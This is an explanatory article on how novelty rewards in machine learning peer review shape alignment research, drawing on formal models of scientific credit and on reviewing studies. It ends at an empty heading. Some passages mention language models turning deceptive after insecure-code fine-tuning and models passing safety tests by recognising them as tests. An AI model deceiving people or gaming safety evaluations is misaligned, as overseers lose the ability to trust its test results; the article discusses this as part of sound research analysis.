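# How novelty incentives in academia shape alignment research

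## What novelty means and how research is rewarded

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It includes training methods, such as adjusting a language model to fit human judgements of its answers; interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model; and tests for deception, cheating and other misbehaviour. Much of this work belongs to machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Alignment researchers at universities, companies and non-profits send many of their papers to the same conferences as other machine learning researchers.

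Researchers in every science work partly for reputation, which goes mainly to people who do something new. Under a convention called the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit. Some critics say rewarding novelty draws alignment researchers towards elaborate methods and away from simple ones, careful tests and replication (repeating a study to see whether its result holds). Others complain that the same system punishes people with ambitious ideas. Both complaints depend on what counts as new and who gives out the credit.

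### How a paper earns credit

A machine learning paper usually appears first as a preprint, a version its authors post online before peer review. They then submit it to a conference. Machine learning researchers publish at conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences give talks there and publish in journals. The most prestigious general machine learning conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

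That puts every paper on a fixed schedule. For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a submission deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September. Reviewers had about four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June. Area chairs, senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers, had ten days in July to write a first summary of the reviews. A journal editor can send a manuscript back for another six months of experiments, but conference organisers have already booked a venue. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains that authors could not reply to new objections that area chairs raised late in the process, because handling the replies fairly would have added weeks and derailed the planning.

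Journals review on a rolling schedule, but their papers get less visibility than papers at the main conferences. NeurIPS (2026) announced that 88 papers from three journals would be presented at the conference to make them more visible. The year before, the main track alone had accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5 per cent, as the NeurIPS chairs reported. ICML (2026) received 24,661 submissions and accepted 6,552, close to 27 per cent. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, put the number of ICML reviewers at over 17,000. If each paper needs three reviews, each reviewer would have about four papers to review.

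The chairs of ICLR, explaining their rules for 2027, wrote that peer review helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. They acknowledged that the impact of research often shows only after years, and defended publication as an intermediate signal. Citations arrive too late to help a student who graduates next summer, but a hiring committee can count accepted papers straight away.

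The ICLR chairs also said that reviewers judge correctness and significance. They called correctness mostly objective but sometimes a huge amount of work to verify. They called significance entirely subjective and defined it as whether a finding is "new, unexpected, and important". A tired reviewer with four papers can form a view on newness much faster than on correctness, so newness may count for more than anyone intended. Chance also affects decisions. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers independently, they disagreed about many of them. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, gives novelty its own line on the review form, with a scale from "Ground-breaking" through "New results" to incremental work.

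Authors write as if novelty counts. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) labelled, sentence by sentence, the qualities presented as good in the 100 most cited ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Novelty appeared in 77 per cent of the papers, performance in 96 per cent and building on past work in 88 per cent, so the typical successful author claimed to have extended existing work in a new way and improved performance. Because the sample contains only highly cited papers, with no rejected or ignored ones for comparison, it cannot show that claiming novelty helped.

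### Four ways of being new

A paper can be novel in some ways and not in others. One kind is method novelty, which means that the technique is new. "Topology- and Uncertainty-Aware Direct Preference Optimization" (*Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning*, Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, 2026) presents a new variant of direct preference optimization, an established way to train a language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked. The title names the two things that the variant adds.

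Research has problem novelty when it asks a new question or poses an existing one in a new way. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could learn good behaviour from a weaker model's flawed labels. This setup stood in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. The question was new, but much of the training was ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

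Surprise is how far a finding departs from what the field expected. In 2025 a group used standard fine-tuning to train language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave hostile or deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to programming, a result few people had expected.

A paper can also be novel by combining pieces of earlier work that nobody had thought to put together. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018), which proposed debate as a way to align AI systems, combined the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, with self-play, in which game programs train against copies of themselves.

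Suppose a team wants a chatbot to stop agreeing with users' mistakes. They use the standard training method, collect ten times as many human comparisons, remove the careless ones and train again, and the result beats every specialised technique in the literature. Anyone who runs a chatbot should prefer this approach to its rivals, but the paper scores close to nothing on all four counts. The method and the problem are both old, hardly anyone will be surprised that more and better data helped, and combining data with training is routine. The one way the team could claim novelty is to present the comparison itself as the surprise, and that works only if the field had expected the specialised techniques to win.

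NeurIPS tells its reviewers that originality doesn't require an entirely new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods, or a demonstrated gain in efficiency, is equally valuable. If reviewers still mark such papers down for lacking a new method, they are going against these instructions.

### The bitter lesson

Some dull papers deserve to be passed over. The case for worrying when a passed-over paper presents a simple scalable method rests largely on one short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Such a method has few parts and keeps improving as data, computing power or model size grows. Sutton (2019) argued in the essay that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten, by a large margin, methods that built in researchers' own knowledge.

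Sutton's examples come from several areas of AI. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that used far more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks with only a few built-in assumptions replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

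Sutton saw a pattern in these cases. Researchers build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and satisfies them personally. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach. Sutton wrote that massively more computation becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". Someone who must show an improvement by the next deadline therefore benefits from adding a clever component, even if growing computing power will make it worthless in a few years.

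"The Bitter Lesson" is sometimes cited for more than it shows. Sutton blamed researchers' short horizons and their fondness for their own ideas, and never mentioned peer review. His four cases are well chosen, but he doesn't count the general methods that used a lot of computing power and failed. In the speech case, the scalable methods were also the newer ones, so a field that didn't reward new methods might have kept its phoneme rules for longer. The lesson also comes from tasks with a clear score, such as winning or losing at chess. A larger model that scores better on a test of good behaviour may be better behaved or just better at recognising tests, so it takes more work to show that an alignment method scales.

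### The charge, link by link

In a 2022 guide to machine learning for people concerned about catastrophic risk, two AI safety researchers applied this worry to the reward system. They argued that reviewers select for complicated methods and discourage simple methods that work, even where the review form asks about impact. They blamed this partly on temperament, because people who go into research like new ideas and so prefer interesting work to useful work and pass over tasks that look boring. They expected the bias to be worst in areas without concrete measures of success, where a paper can be accepted because reviewers find it interesting, and they blamed it for fads that last for years. They also thought that academics drift towards problems where a clever idea can raise the score, and away from those where progress comes from scale.

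They offered no measurements for the claim about complicated methods, but it has some support from people who run peer review. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main conferences on language technology, gives its reviewers a list of common but poor reasons for criticising a paper, collected over past conferences. One is "This method is too simple", to which ACL Rolling Review responds that complexity is not the aim and that simpler solutions are preferable because they are less brittle and easier to deploy. The list also includes complaints that results are unsurprising or not novel. This suggests that reviewers do make these criticisms, but the list doesn't show how often they do or how many papers are rejected as a result.

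The charge is really a chain of four claims, and each of them could be false while the others hold:

1. Evaluators (reviewers, hiring committees and funders) pay a novelty premium for new methods: extra credit for being new, with usefulness and correctness held fixed.
2. Researchers respond to that premium.
3. Simple methods get less attention, as a result, than their performance deserves.
4. Alignment researchers work under the same pressure.

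There is little doubt that researchers respond to incentives of some kind. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by ICML chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, announces tighter rules against "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. ICML has also warned that noisy review scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope that some are accepted by chance. Both examples concern the incentive to get papers accepted, but neither shows that researchers choose different methods in order to look new. Some researchers may change only how they write up their work. They may use a simple method, add a theorem and an extra loss term for the reviewers, and drop both when they build something. Published methods would then look more elaborate than the ones researchers use in practice.

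Rewarding novelty does not necessarily cause useful work to be neglected either. Companies can develop methods that academics neglect, since a company earns money from a method that works whether or not it is novel. Alignment researchers may also escape some of the pressure to be novel, because many of them have employers and funders outside universities. But according to the 2022 argument, interesting work crowds out useful work when success is hard to measure. Success in alignment is hard to measure, so the problem could also be worse there.

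### The opposite charge

Other critics think the system is too cautious, and ACL Rolling Review supports them as well. The same list of poor criticisms includes the complaints that a paper has no precedent in the literature and that its results contradict what the reviewer would expect. The organisers respond to the first that "papers that are more novel tend to be harder to publish". They also admit that it is inherently difficult to find qualified reviewers for very novel work.

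Reviewers have a few weeks to judge a paper, and they do so mostly by comparison. An improvement to a known technique comes with a baseline (an existing or simple method to compare it with) and usually a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score). A new question often has neither, so researchers have to defend their measure of success as well as their result. Several strangers must then agree in a short discussion, and when only one in four papers is accepted, a single unconvinced reviewer can be enough to get a paper rejected. Researchers who foresee this have good reason to split a safe idea into three papers instead of spending three years on a risky one. In alignment, this would discourage research on systems that nobody has built yet and conceptual work that no current benchmark measures.

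This charge has the same structure as the other one. For it to hold, evaluators must rate ambitious work below safer work of equal merit, researchers must retreat from ambitious work, valuable ideas must go undeveloped as a result, and the pressure must reach alignment research. The organisers of NeurIPS evidently see some risk that ambitious work is marked down. For 2026 they created a separate category, "Concept & Feasibility", with a high bar, for highly novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper. The category's existence is stronger evidence that the organisers are worried than that reviewers mark such work down.

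The two charges conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of novelty. A reviewer who likes new components in familiar problems but distrusts unfamiliar problems would prompt both complaints. The remedies do conflict, because if conferences told reviewers to care less about novelty, the chatbot team would gain, but the people with the strange new question might lose the one argument in their favour. A simple project can also be the most ambitious one available, such as betting a laboratory's budget on a plain method and a great deal of computing power, as Sutton's lesson recommends.

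### What the evidence can settle

No single kind of evidence reaches the whole chain, for either charge.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Whether a reward for being new or first can, on stated assumptions, pull people away from useful work | How large the effect is in a real field |
| Experiments on evaluators | Whether novelty itself changes a score, when experimenters vary it and keep the rest the same | Whether other evaluators would behave alike |
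| Review records | How scores go with novelty across thousands of papers | Whether the newer papers were also better |
| Publication and citation records | What researchers chose to work on, and what paid | What they would have chosen under other rewards |
| Re-tests (later comparisons of published methods under equal conditions) | Whether elaborate methods beat a well-tuned baseline | Why people published them |
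| Case histories | Who tried what, in which order, and what they said at the time | How typical the case is |
| Testimony | What researchers, employers and funders believe drives them | Whether they are right about their own motives |
| Trials of new rewards | Whether behaviour changes when the reward does | Whether the change would last or spread |

The neglect of simple methods will be the hardest part to establish, because a method that nobody tried leaves no record. The closest substitute is a re-test in which an old, simple method, properly tuned, matches its successors. But novelty incentives may not be the cause of such a result. Researchers who need to beat a baseline have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, and they would have that reason even in a field that rewarded only performance.

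## Formal models of how credit steers the choice of research

Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of researchers who work for credit. The models show the conditions under which a reward helps or harms science, which intuition can get wrong. In one influential model, for example, scientists who seek prizes serve science better than scientists who seek the truth.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess at the structure by building models out of sticks and balls. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so high-minded chemists, who judge each method on its merits, all choose it. If only guesswork would reveal the structure, they never find it. The community would have done better to divide its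 chemists between the two methods, but no individual had a reason to choose the less promising one.

Kitcher then imagined a neighbouring country of ruthless egoists who want the prize for solving the structure. If a method works, each person using it has an equal chance of the prize. Once crystallography, the stronger method, gets crowded, a chemist has a better chance of winning with the weaker method because fewer people are using it, so the desire for the prize leads chemists to divide between the two methods.

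A return function gives the probability that a method succeeds when n people work on it. In Kitcher's simplest version this is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly extra people help. With N people in all, the community does best to put (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k) of them on the first method. Some should therefore work on the second method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN, which happens when the workforce is large, when extra people help quickly, or when p₁ and p₂ are similar.

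In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) generalised the idea by treating any system of scientific rewards as a way to allocate people and money among research programmes. He argued that the priority rule does this especially well where a second success adds little to the first.

The priority rule differs from a novelty premium because the winner's method can be old. It still pushes researchers towards neglected approaches, though sometimes not strongly enough.

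### Six researchers and two approaches

Suppose six researchers want to solve one alignment problem. Approach A is established and promising, and B is newer and less promising. With n people on it, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ), so each extra person halves the gap between the approach's chance of success and its maximum. This is Kitcher's function with k equal to ln 2, and the numbers are made up. The two approaches succeed or fail independently. A success earns one unit of credit, which the people on that approach share equally.

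With four people on A and two on B, A succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9375 = 0.5625 and B with probability 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. Both fail with probability 0.4375 × 0.775 = 0.339, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 66.1 per cent. Each person on A can expect 0.5625/4 = 0.141 units of credit, and each person on B 0.225/2 = 0.113. The same steps give the other rows.

| People on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds | Credit per person on A | Credit per person on B |
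|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 59.1% | – | 59.1% | 0.098 | – |
| 5 and 1 | 58.1% | 15.0% | 64.4% | 0.116 | 0.150 |
| 4 and 2 | 56.3% | 22.5% | 66.1% | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 3 and 3 | 52.5% | 26.3% | 65.0% | 0.175 | 0.088 |
| 2 and 4 | 45.0% | 28.1% | 60.5% | 0.225 | 0.070 |
| 1 and 5 | 30.0% | 29.1% | 50.3% | 0.300 | 0.058 |
| 0 and 6 | – | 29.5% | 29.5% | – | 0.049 |

The best split is 4 people on A and 2 on B, but self-interest leads one person to leave B. Someone on B expects 0.113 and would get 0.116 as the fifth person on A. At 5 and 1, nobody gains by moving. Someone on A would drop from 0.116 to 0.113 by switching, and the person on B would drop from 0.150 to 0.098. The group ends up with a 64.4 per cent chance of success, better than the 59.1 per cent of the high-minded chemists but less than the best split would give.

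The shortfall arises because a newcomer receives an average share of the credit, however little they add to the chance of success. The fifth person on A takes a fifth of the credit but raises A's chance of success by less than 2 percentage points, while the second person on B raises B's chance by 7.5 points.

A novelty premium can correct this. If B's credit is multiplied by 1.5, a person on B can expect 0.225 alone, 0.169 with one colleague and 0.131 with two. With five people on A and one on B, someone on A now gains by moving, because their expected credit rises from 0.116 to 0.169. With four on A and two on B, which is the best split, nobody gains by moving. A person who left A would drop from 0.141 to 0.131, and a person who left B would drop from 0.169 to 0.116.

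Tripling the credit for B draws too many people to it. The group settles with two people on A and four on B, which gives a 60.5 per cent chance of success. Nobody gains by switching, because each person on B expects 0.211 in credit and would expect 0.175 as the third person on A, while each person on A expects 0.225 and would expect 0.174 as the fifth person on B.

A fairly wide range of multipliers, from about 1.03 to 1.61, produces the best split. Between 1.61 and 2.49 the group divides evenly, which is still slightly better than having no premium. The premium does net harm only above 2.49, and even the tripled premium is better than putting everyone on A. So evidence that reviewers reward novelty wouldn't by itself show that they reward it too much.

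### Where the premium lands

In the example, only B earns the premium, because it is the newer approach. Real reviewers judge papers rather than approaches, so a researcher on A can also earn it by inventing a new component and writing the paper around it. If everyone on both approaches receives the same premium, all the credit figures rise in proportion, nobody has a reason to move, and the split stays at 5 and 1. The premium then rewards novelty without making the field more diverse, and researchers have spent some of their time on the new components.

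The outcome can be even worse. Suppose B is a simple, scalable method that reviewers find dull, and A is fashionable and easy to embellish. Doubling A's credit makes a sixth place on A worth 0.197, more than the 0.150 that the last person on B expects, so that person leaves too and the chance of success drops to 59.1 per cent. The argument for a premium is therefore strongest for approaches that differ in kind. It is weak for variants of one technique, which are the subject of much of the criticism of method novelty in alignment. Variants would also tend to fail for the same reasons, contrary to the assumption of independence.

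Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two methods can succeed, which simplified the algebra. Under that assumption, splitting the six researchers 4 and 2 is as good as splitting them 3 and 3, no other split is better, and self-interest still produces 5 and 1. Other assumptions matter more. Muldoon and Weisberg challenged two of them: that researchers know how many colleagues are working on each approach, and that they know each approach's chance of success. According to Weisberg's research summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening either assumption changes the models' behaviour qualitatively. For instance, if the six researchers believe B is half as promising as it really is, a researcher working alone on B would expect only 0.075 units of credit, less than the sixth person on A, so everyone stays on A.

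Kitcher also found a problem with approaches that need a critical mass of researchers. If one person working on B achieves almost nothing, nobody wants to be first, and a large community can get stuck on A however selfish its members are. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once. Alignment has such people, since a research lead at an AI company can assign a team to an unpopular approach if the lead is willing.

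The models assume that everyone recognises a success, which is the assumption alignment satisfies least well. Chemists can check a proposed structure, but a language model may pass a safety test only because it detects that it is being tested, so credit may go to work that merely looks successful. Strevens's condition is also doubtful, because a second, independent way of catching a deceptive model is valuable if the first might fail, yet the priority rule gives little credit for it.

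In *Novelty versus Replicability*, Romero (2017) objected that Kitcher and Strevens tacitly assume that published findings replicate, although evidence about science gives reason to doubt this. Romero also argued that the priority rule systematically discourages other teams from checking those findings. A community can therefore divide its effort well among rival approaches and still be wrong about which one worked.

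### How credit changes the care people take

Kitcher's model covers only researchers' choice of what to work on. The standard model of how they divide their time within a project comes from economics. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in "Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses", considered an employee with several tasks, some easier for the employer to measure than others. In the simplest case, two tasks draw on the same limited attention and the employer can measure only the first. On a flat salary, the employee is willing to do a reasonable amount of both. If the employer pays a bonus for the first task, an hour on it earns more than an hour on the second, so the employee shifts effort to the first even though nobody has decided that the second is unimportant. If the second task is essential, the employer may do best to pay no bonus. The usual example is teachers paid according to their pupils'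 test scores.

For a machine learning paper, the new component is the measured task in Holmström and Milgrom's model, since reviewers can see it at once but can't see whether the researchers spent two days or two months tuning the baseline. The model's result, that rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one, depends on the tasks competing for the same time, as they do for a student with a May deadline. The competition is weaker where one task helps with the other, as when a researcher has to understand the old method to improve on it. Some alignment researchers also care a great deal about whether their methods work, and it takes a larger reward to pull them away from careful testing. Holmström and Milgrom's argument is still the most direct formal support for the complaint that novelty crowds out checking. However, it covers anything easy to observe, including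 high benchmark scores in a field that rewarded them.

Research can become less careful even if researchers don't respond to incentives. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argued that weak methods can spread through a field where everyone is honest. Selection requires that methods vary, that the variation affects who succeeds, and that successors inherit it. Laboratories differ in their habits, those that publish more place more of their students in research jobs, and the students carry the habits with them.

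Their model simulates a population of laboratories that test hypotheses and publish. Each laboratory has a power (the chance of detecting a true effect), an effort and a rate at which it replicates earlier findings instead of testing new hypotheses. More effort reduces false positives but slows the laboratory down. With power W and effort e, the false positive rate is W/(1 + (1 − W)e). At a power of 0.8, an effort of 75 gives the conventional 5 per cent and an effort of 1 gives 67 per cent. Old laboratories die, and new ones copy the methods of those with the most publications, with small random changes.

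Effort collapsed in repeated runs, and the false positive rate rose to about 67 per cent. If laboratories test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, a power of 0.8 yields 80 true positives. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, they also announce 45 false positives, about a third of all their discoveries. At 67 per cent, they announce about 600 false positives, nearly nine in ten of their discoveries.

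Replication did not stop effort from falling in the simulated field. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found that a coding error had stopped the replication rate from affecting a laboratory's success. In the corrected version, laboratories at first replicated more, because quick, careless replications were an easy way to publish. After about 730,000 steps, nearly all the work was replication. By then effort had fallen so far that careless new findings, which earned more credit each, had become the better strategy, and replication declined again. Smaldino and McElreath (2023), in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, accepted the error and kept their conclusion. The corrected result also suggests that rewarding replications may not fix a field if nobody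 checks how well they are done.

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for evidence outside the simulation, collecting 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and did not improve, despite decades of complaints. That fits their account, although researchers short of money or subjects would also run small studies.

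The decline occurs only if careless methods produce more papers and errors go unpunished. The first condition holds in alignment research, because skimping on the baseline saves time. The second holds only partly, because other teams can often rerun published code within days, and a company that adopts a method for its own models has a strong interest in finding out if it doesn't work. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, reproduced the decline in their own simulation, then tested whether random audits could stop it. Alignment has no such audits, but outsiders' reruns partly substitute for them when researchers release their code and the experiment doesn't need a frontier model. Selection in these simulations acts mainly on the number of papers, and novelty matters only because a new positive result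 earns more credit than a replication.

### Racing to be first

Credit for priority also affects how long people spend on a project. In the model of Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, two scientists may be working on the same project without seeing each other's progress. A scientist who spends time m on it gets an expected reward of

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πw + (1 − π)l]

where P is the project's potential and Q(m) its quality, which rises with time. The first factor discounts later rewards. The bracket is the scientist's expected share of credit: w for the winner, a smaller l for the loser, and π for the probability of winning. More time improves Q and reduces π. Since important projects attract more rivals, the model implies that scientists rush the most important work and do it worst.

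Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, offers an unusually good test because scientists deposit their structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data, regardless of how interesting it is. Hill and Stein predicted each protein's citations from what scientists knew about it beforehand and used the prediction as a measure of potential. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were over 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap also appeared among structures by the same lead researcher.

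To check whether important proteins are simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover as many proteins as possible. These teams published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as the proteins' potential rose, but much less steeply. From the difference between the two slopes, Hill and Stein attribute about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations to competition. They think this may understate the effect, because the genomics groups probably raced a little as well.

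They also ran an experiment on 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a project with a likely competitor expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined having none. The competitive group also planned slightly fewer checks, by 3.4 per cent on an index of six. These answers describe only what respondents intended to do. Across ten fields and 8,237 respondents, the results were mostly in the same direction.

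Researchers have reason to race only if coming second carries a real penalty. A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), estimated that penalty from 1,611 races between teams that had independently finished the same structure. The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winner, which left it with 44 per cent of the pair's total, whereas a strict priority rule would have given it none. But structural biologists expected a penalty of 59 per cent. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when in the data it was 3 per cent. Because people act on the penalty they expect, researchers can rush as they would in a winner-take-all contest even when credit is shared more evenly.

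The result applies to fields where researchers agree in advance on which projects matter, lose something by finishing second, and produce better work by spending longer on it. Alignment meets these conditions unevenly. After a striking result, several groups can see the same obvious follow-up experiment and post a preprint within weeks, but much conceptual work has no agreed list of problems to race through. Alignment researchers can also often fix a rushed experiment by changing a few lines of code and running it again, unless the run used a great deal of computing power. By contrast, improving a protein structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, which is why Hill and Stein estimate the cost of redoing rushed structures in the billions of dollars. Nothing in the model makes a racing scientist prefer elaborate methods, and a scientist in a hurry might well pick the simplest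 one that works.

### Young ideas and tired reviewers

In the examples so far, new work has attracted credit. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in "Stagnation and Scientific Incentives", described a reward system that drives scientists away from new work. In their account, a few people first explore a raw idea without knowing whether it will lead anywhere. If it survives, others join, it produces breakthroughs, and then a crowd refines it. Most citations come from the crowd. Bhattacharya and Packalen argued that once universities and funders began to judge scientists by citations, scientists moved towards established ideas and fewer of them did the exploratory work on which later breakthroughs depend. They proposed rewarding novelty alongside citations, which puts them in favour of a premium like the one in the six-person example.

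The argument depends on early explorers getting little of the credit when an idea succeeds. That may not be true in alignment, because researchers in such a small field may remember who opened a subject and keep citing the paper. People who explore ideas that fail are worse off, because hardly anyone cites a dead end. Publication records could be used to test whether early work is at a disadvantage in citation counts.

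The most recent model, in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), links authors' choices to those of their reviewers. Authors choose between work designed for acceptance and exploratory work. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxies, which are easily spotted signs of merit such as polish and familiar structure. In each group, the better-rewarded choice gradually spreads.

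In their illustrative example, an acceptance is worth 1, and producing a paper subtracts 0.1 from the author's payoff if the paper is acceptance-oriented and 0.2 if it is exploratory. Careful reviewers accept 45 per cent of acceptance-oriented papers and 65 per cent of exploratory ones, so the payoffs are 0.35 and 0.45, and authors do better to explore. Reviewers who use proxies reverse the acceptance rates, which changes the payoffs to 0.55 and 0.25. Authors therefore switch to acceptance-oriented work once more than a quarter of reviews rely on proxies. Reviewers switch to proxies once more than half of authors write for acceptance, because those authors increase the reviewing load.

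This gives two stable outcomes under the same rules. In the first, authors explore and reviewers read carefully, and in the second, neither does. In the second, an author who starts exploring alone gets more rejections, and a reviewer who starts reading carefully alone just has more work. Venues accept 65 per cent of papers in both, so publication counts can't distinguish them. If an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 of an exploratory one to science, the value per submission is 0.65 in the first outcome and 0.39 in the second. If it is worth 1.2, the second outcome is better. Liu and colleagues included that case, which matters for alignment research because an incremental paper that scales up a plain method could well be worth more than an exploratory one.

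The trap exists only if authors' shortcuts make reviewers' shortcuts more attractive, and vice versa. ICLR, which reviews some alignment papers, handled 76,139 reviews of 19,525 submissions in 2026, so heavier loads plausibly push alignment's reviewers towards proxies. It is less clear which work those proxies favour. If tired reviewers trust familiar formats, the model describes the neglect of ambitious work. If they look for a named new component, the same equations describe the opposite complaint, that authors add components to get accepted. Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and didn't estimate either side's response from conference data.

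In one of their variations, the good regime becomes unstable even if every reviewer is careful. Suppose an author can produce two acceptance-oriented papers in the time one exploratory paper takes. With careful reviewers, the two papers are worth 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 to the author, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory one. AI systems that write code and draft manuscripts reduce the work needed to produce the second acceptance-oriented paper, including for alignment researchers.

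## What experiments and review records show about evaluators

Any model of scientific credit has to include an assumption about how evaluators treat new work, and two careful studies that measured this found opposite results. In one, evaluators of medical grant proposals gave the most novel ones lower scores. In the other, 49 scientific journals accepted novel papers slightly more often than others.

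Both findings are correlations. Novel proposals may also be vaguer or riskier, so novelty itself may not be the reason for their low scores. Random assignment rules out such alternative explanations, but only for the effects of whatever is randomized. Experimenters can easily randomize who reviews a proposal, but randomizing its novelty is much harder because making an idea more or less novel usually turns it into a different idea.

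### Grant proposals

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) recruited 142 researchers at a US medical school to evaluate 150 proposals for seed grants the school was offering for research on hormone-related disease. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, which gave 2,130 scores. They rated each proposal's likely impact on disease care, patients or research from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

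Evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals, so the experiment gives causal evidence about expertise. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's publications. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did, and the standard deviation of scores was 2.6. If only the closest experts' scores had counted, the average proposal would have moved about 32 places in the ranking.

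Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists are harsher because they notice more flaws. Rivalry is a less likely explanation, since scores fell smoothly as proposals got closer to the evaluator's field, with no extra drop for the very closest. The effect may even help people who pose unfamiliar problems, because few specialists can find fault with them.

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators tended to give novel proposals lower scores. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical research. A proposal with 12 keywords, about the average, has 66 pairs. In a straight-line fit, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points below the least novel. But scores rose with novelty at low levels, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Experts and outsiders penalised novelty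 about equally.

Boudreau and colleagues did not assign novelty at random, so they had to adjust for the proposal's topic and length, the author's publication record and other differences. They had all of this information for only 689 scores, which cover roughly 50 proposals at about 14 evaluators each. The most novel fifth may be only about ten proposals. The adjustments explain nearly all the variation between proposals, which Boudreau and colleagues take as a sign that they missed little. But with so few proposals, a long list of adjustments will explain nearly all the variation even if it omits important differences. They also concede that very novel proposals may really be worth less on average. The evidence for a novelty penalty is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the effect of expertise.

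### Finished papers

*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) draws on confidential review files from two publishers, covering 20,538 manuscripts sent to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 sent to 47 physics journals. The study measured how unusual each pairing of journals cited in a paper was, compared with random citing. A paper's novelty score came from its most unusual pairings and its conventionality score from its typical ones, so a paper could score high on both.

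Journals accepted papers in the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than those in the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32 per cent. Conventionality made a bigger difference, with the most conventional fifth accepted 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. *Cell* was an exception and preferred less conventional papers. The papers that did best mostly drew on familiar literature and added a few unusual combinations.

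The preference for novelty came mainly from editors. Across the journals with data on reviewer recommendations, reviewers were about as positive towards novel papers as towards others. Editors sent novel papers out for review more often. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors also accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell*, that gap was 18 points.

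This evidence is also correlational, and it leaves out many rejected papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues generally needed a published version of a paper to measure its novelty, so they lost rejected papers that were never published elsewhere. About half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing, and only 6,785 of 44,350 physics submissions remained. If novel papers are harder to publish elsewhere after a rejection, their measured advantage is too large. A check on 2,778 *Cell* manuscripts in their original form gave similar results, but those papers had all been published too.

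### Reconciling the two studies

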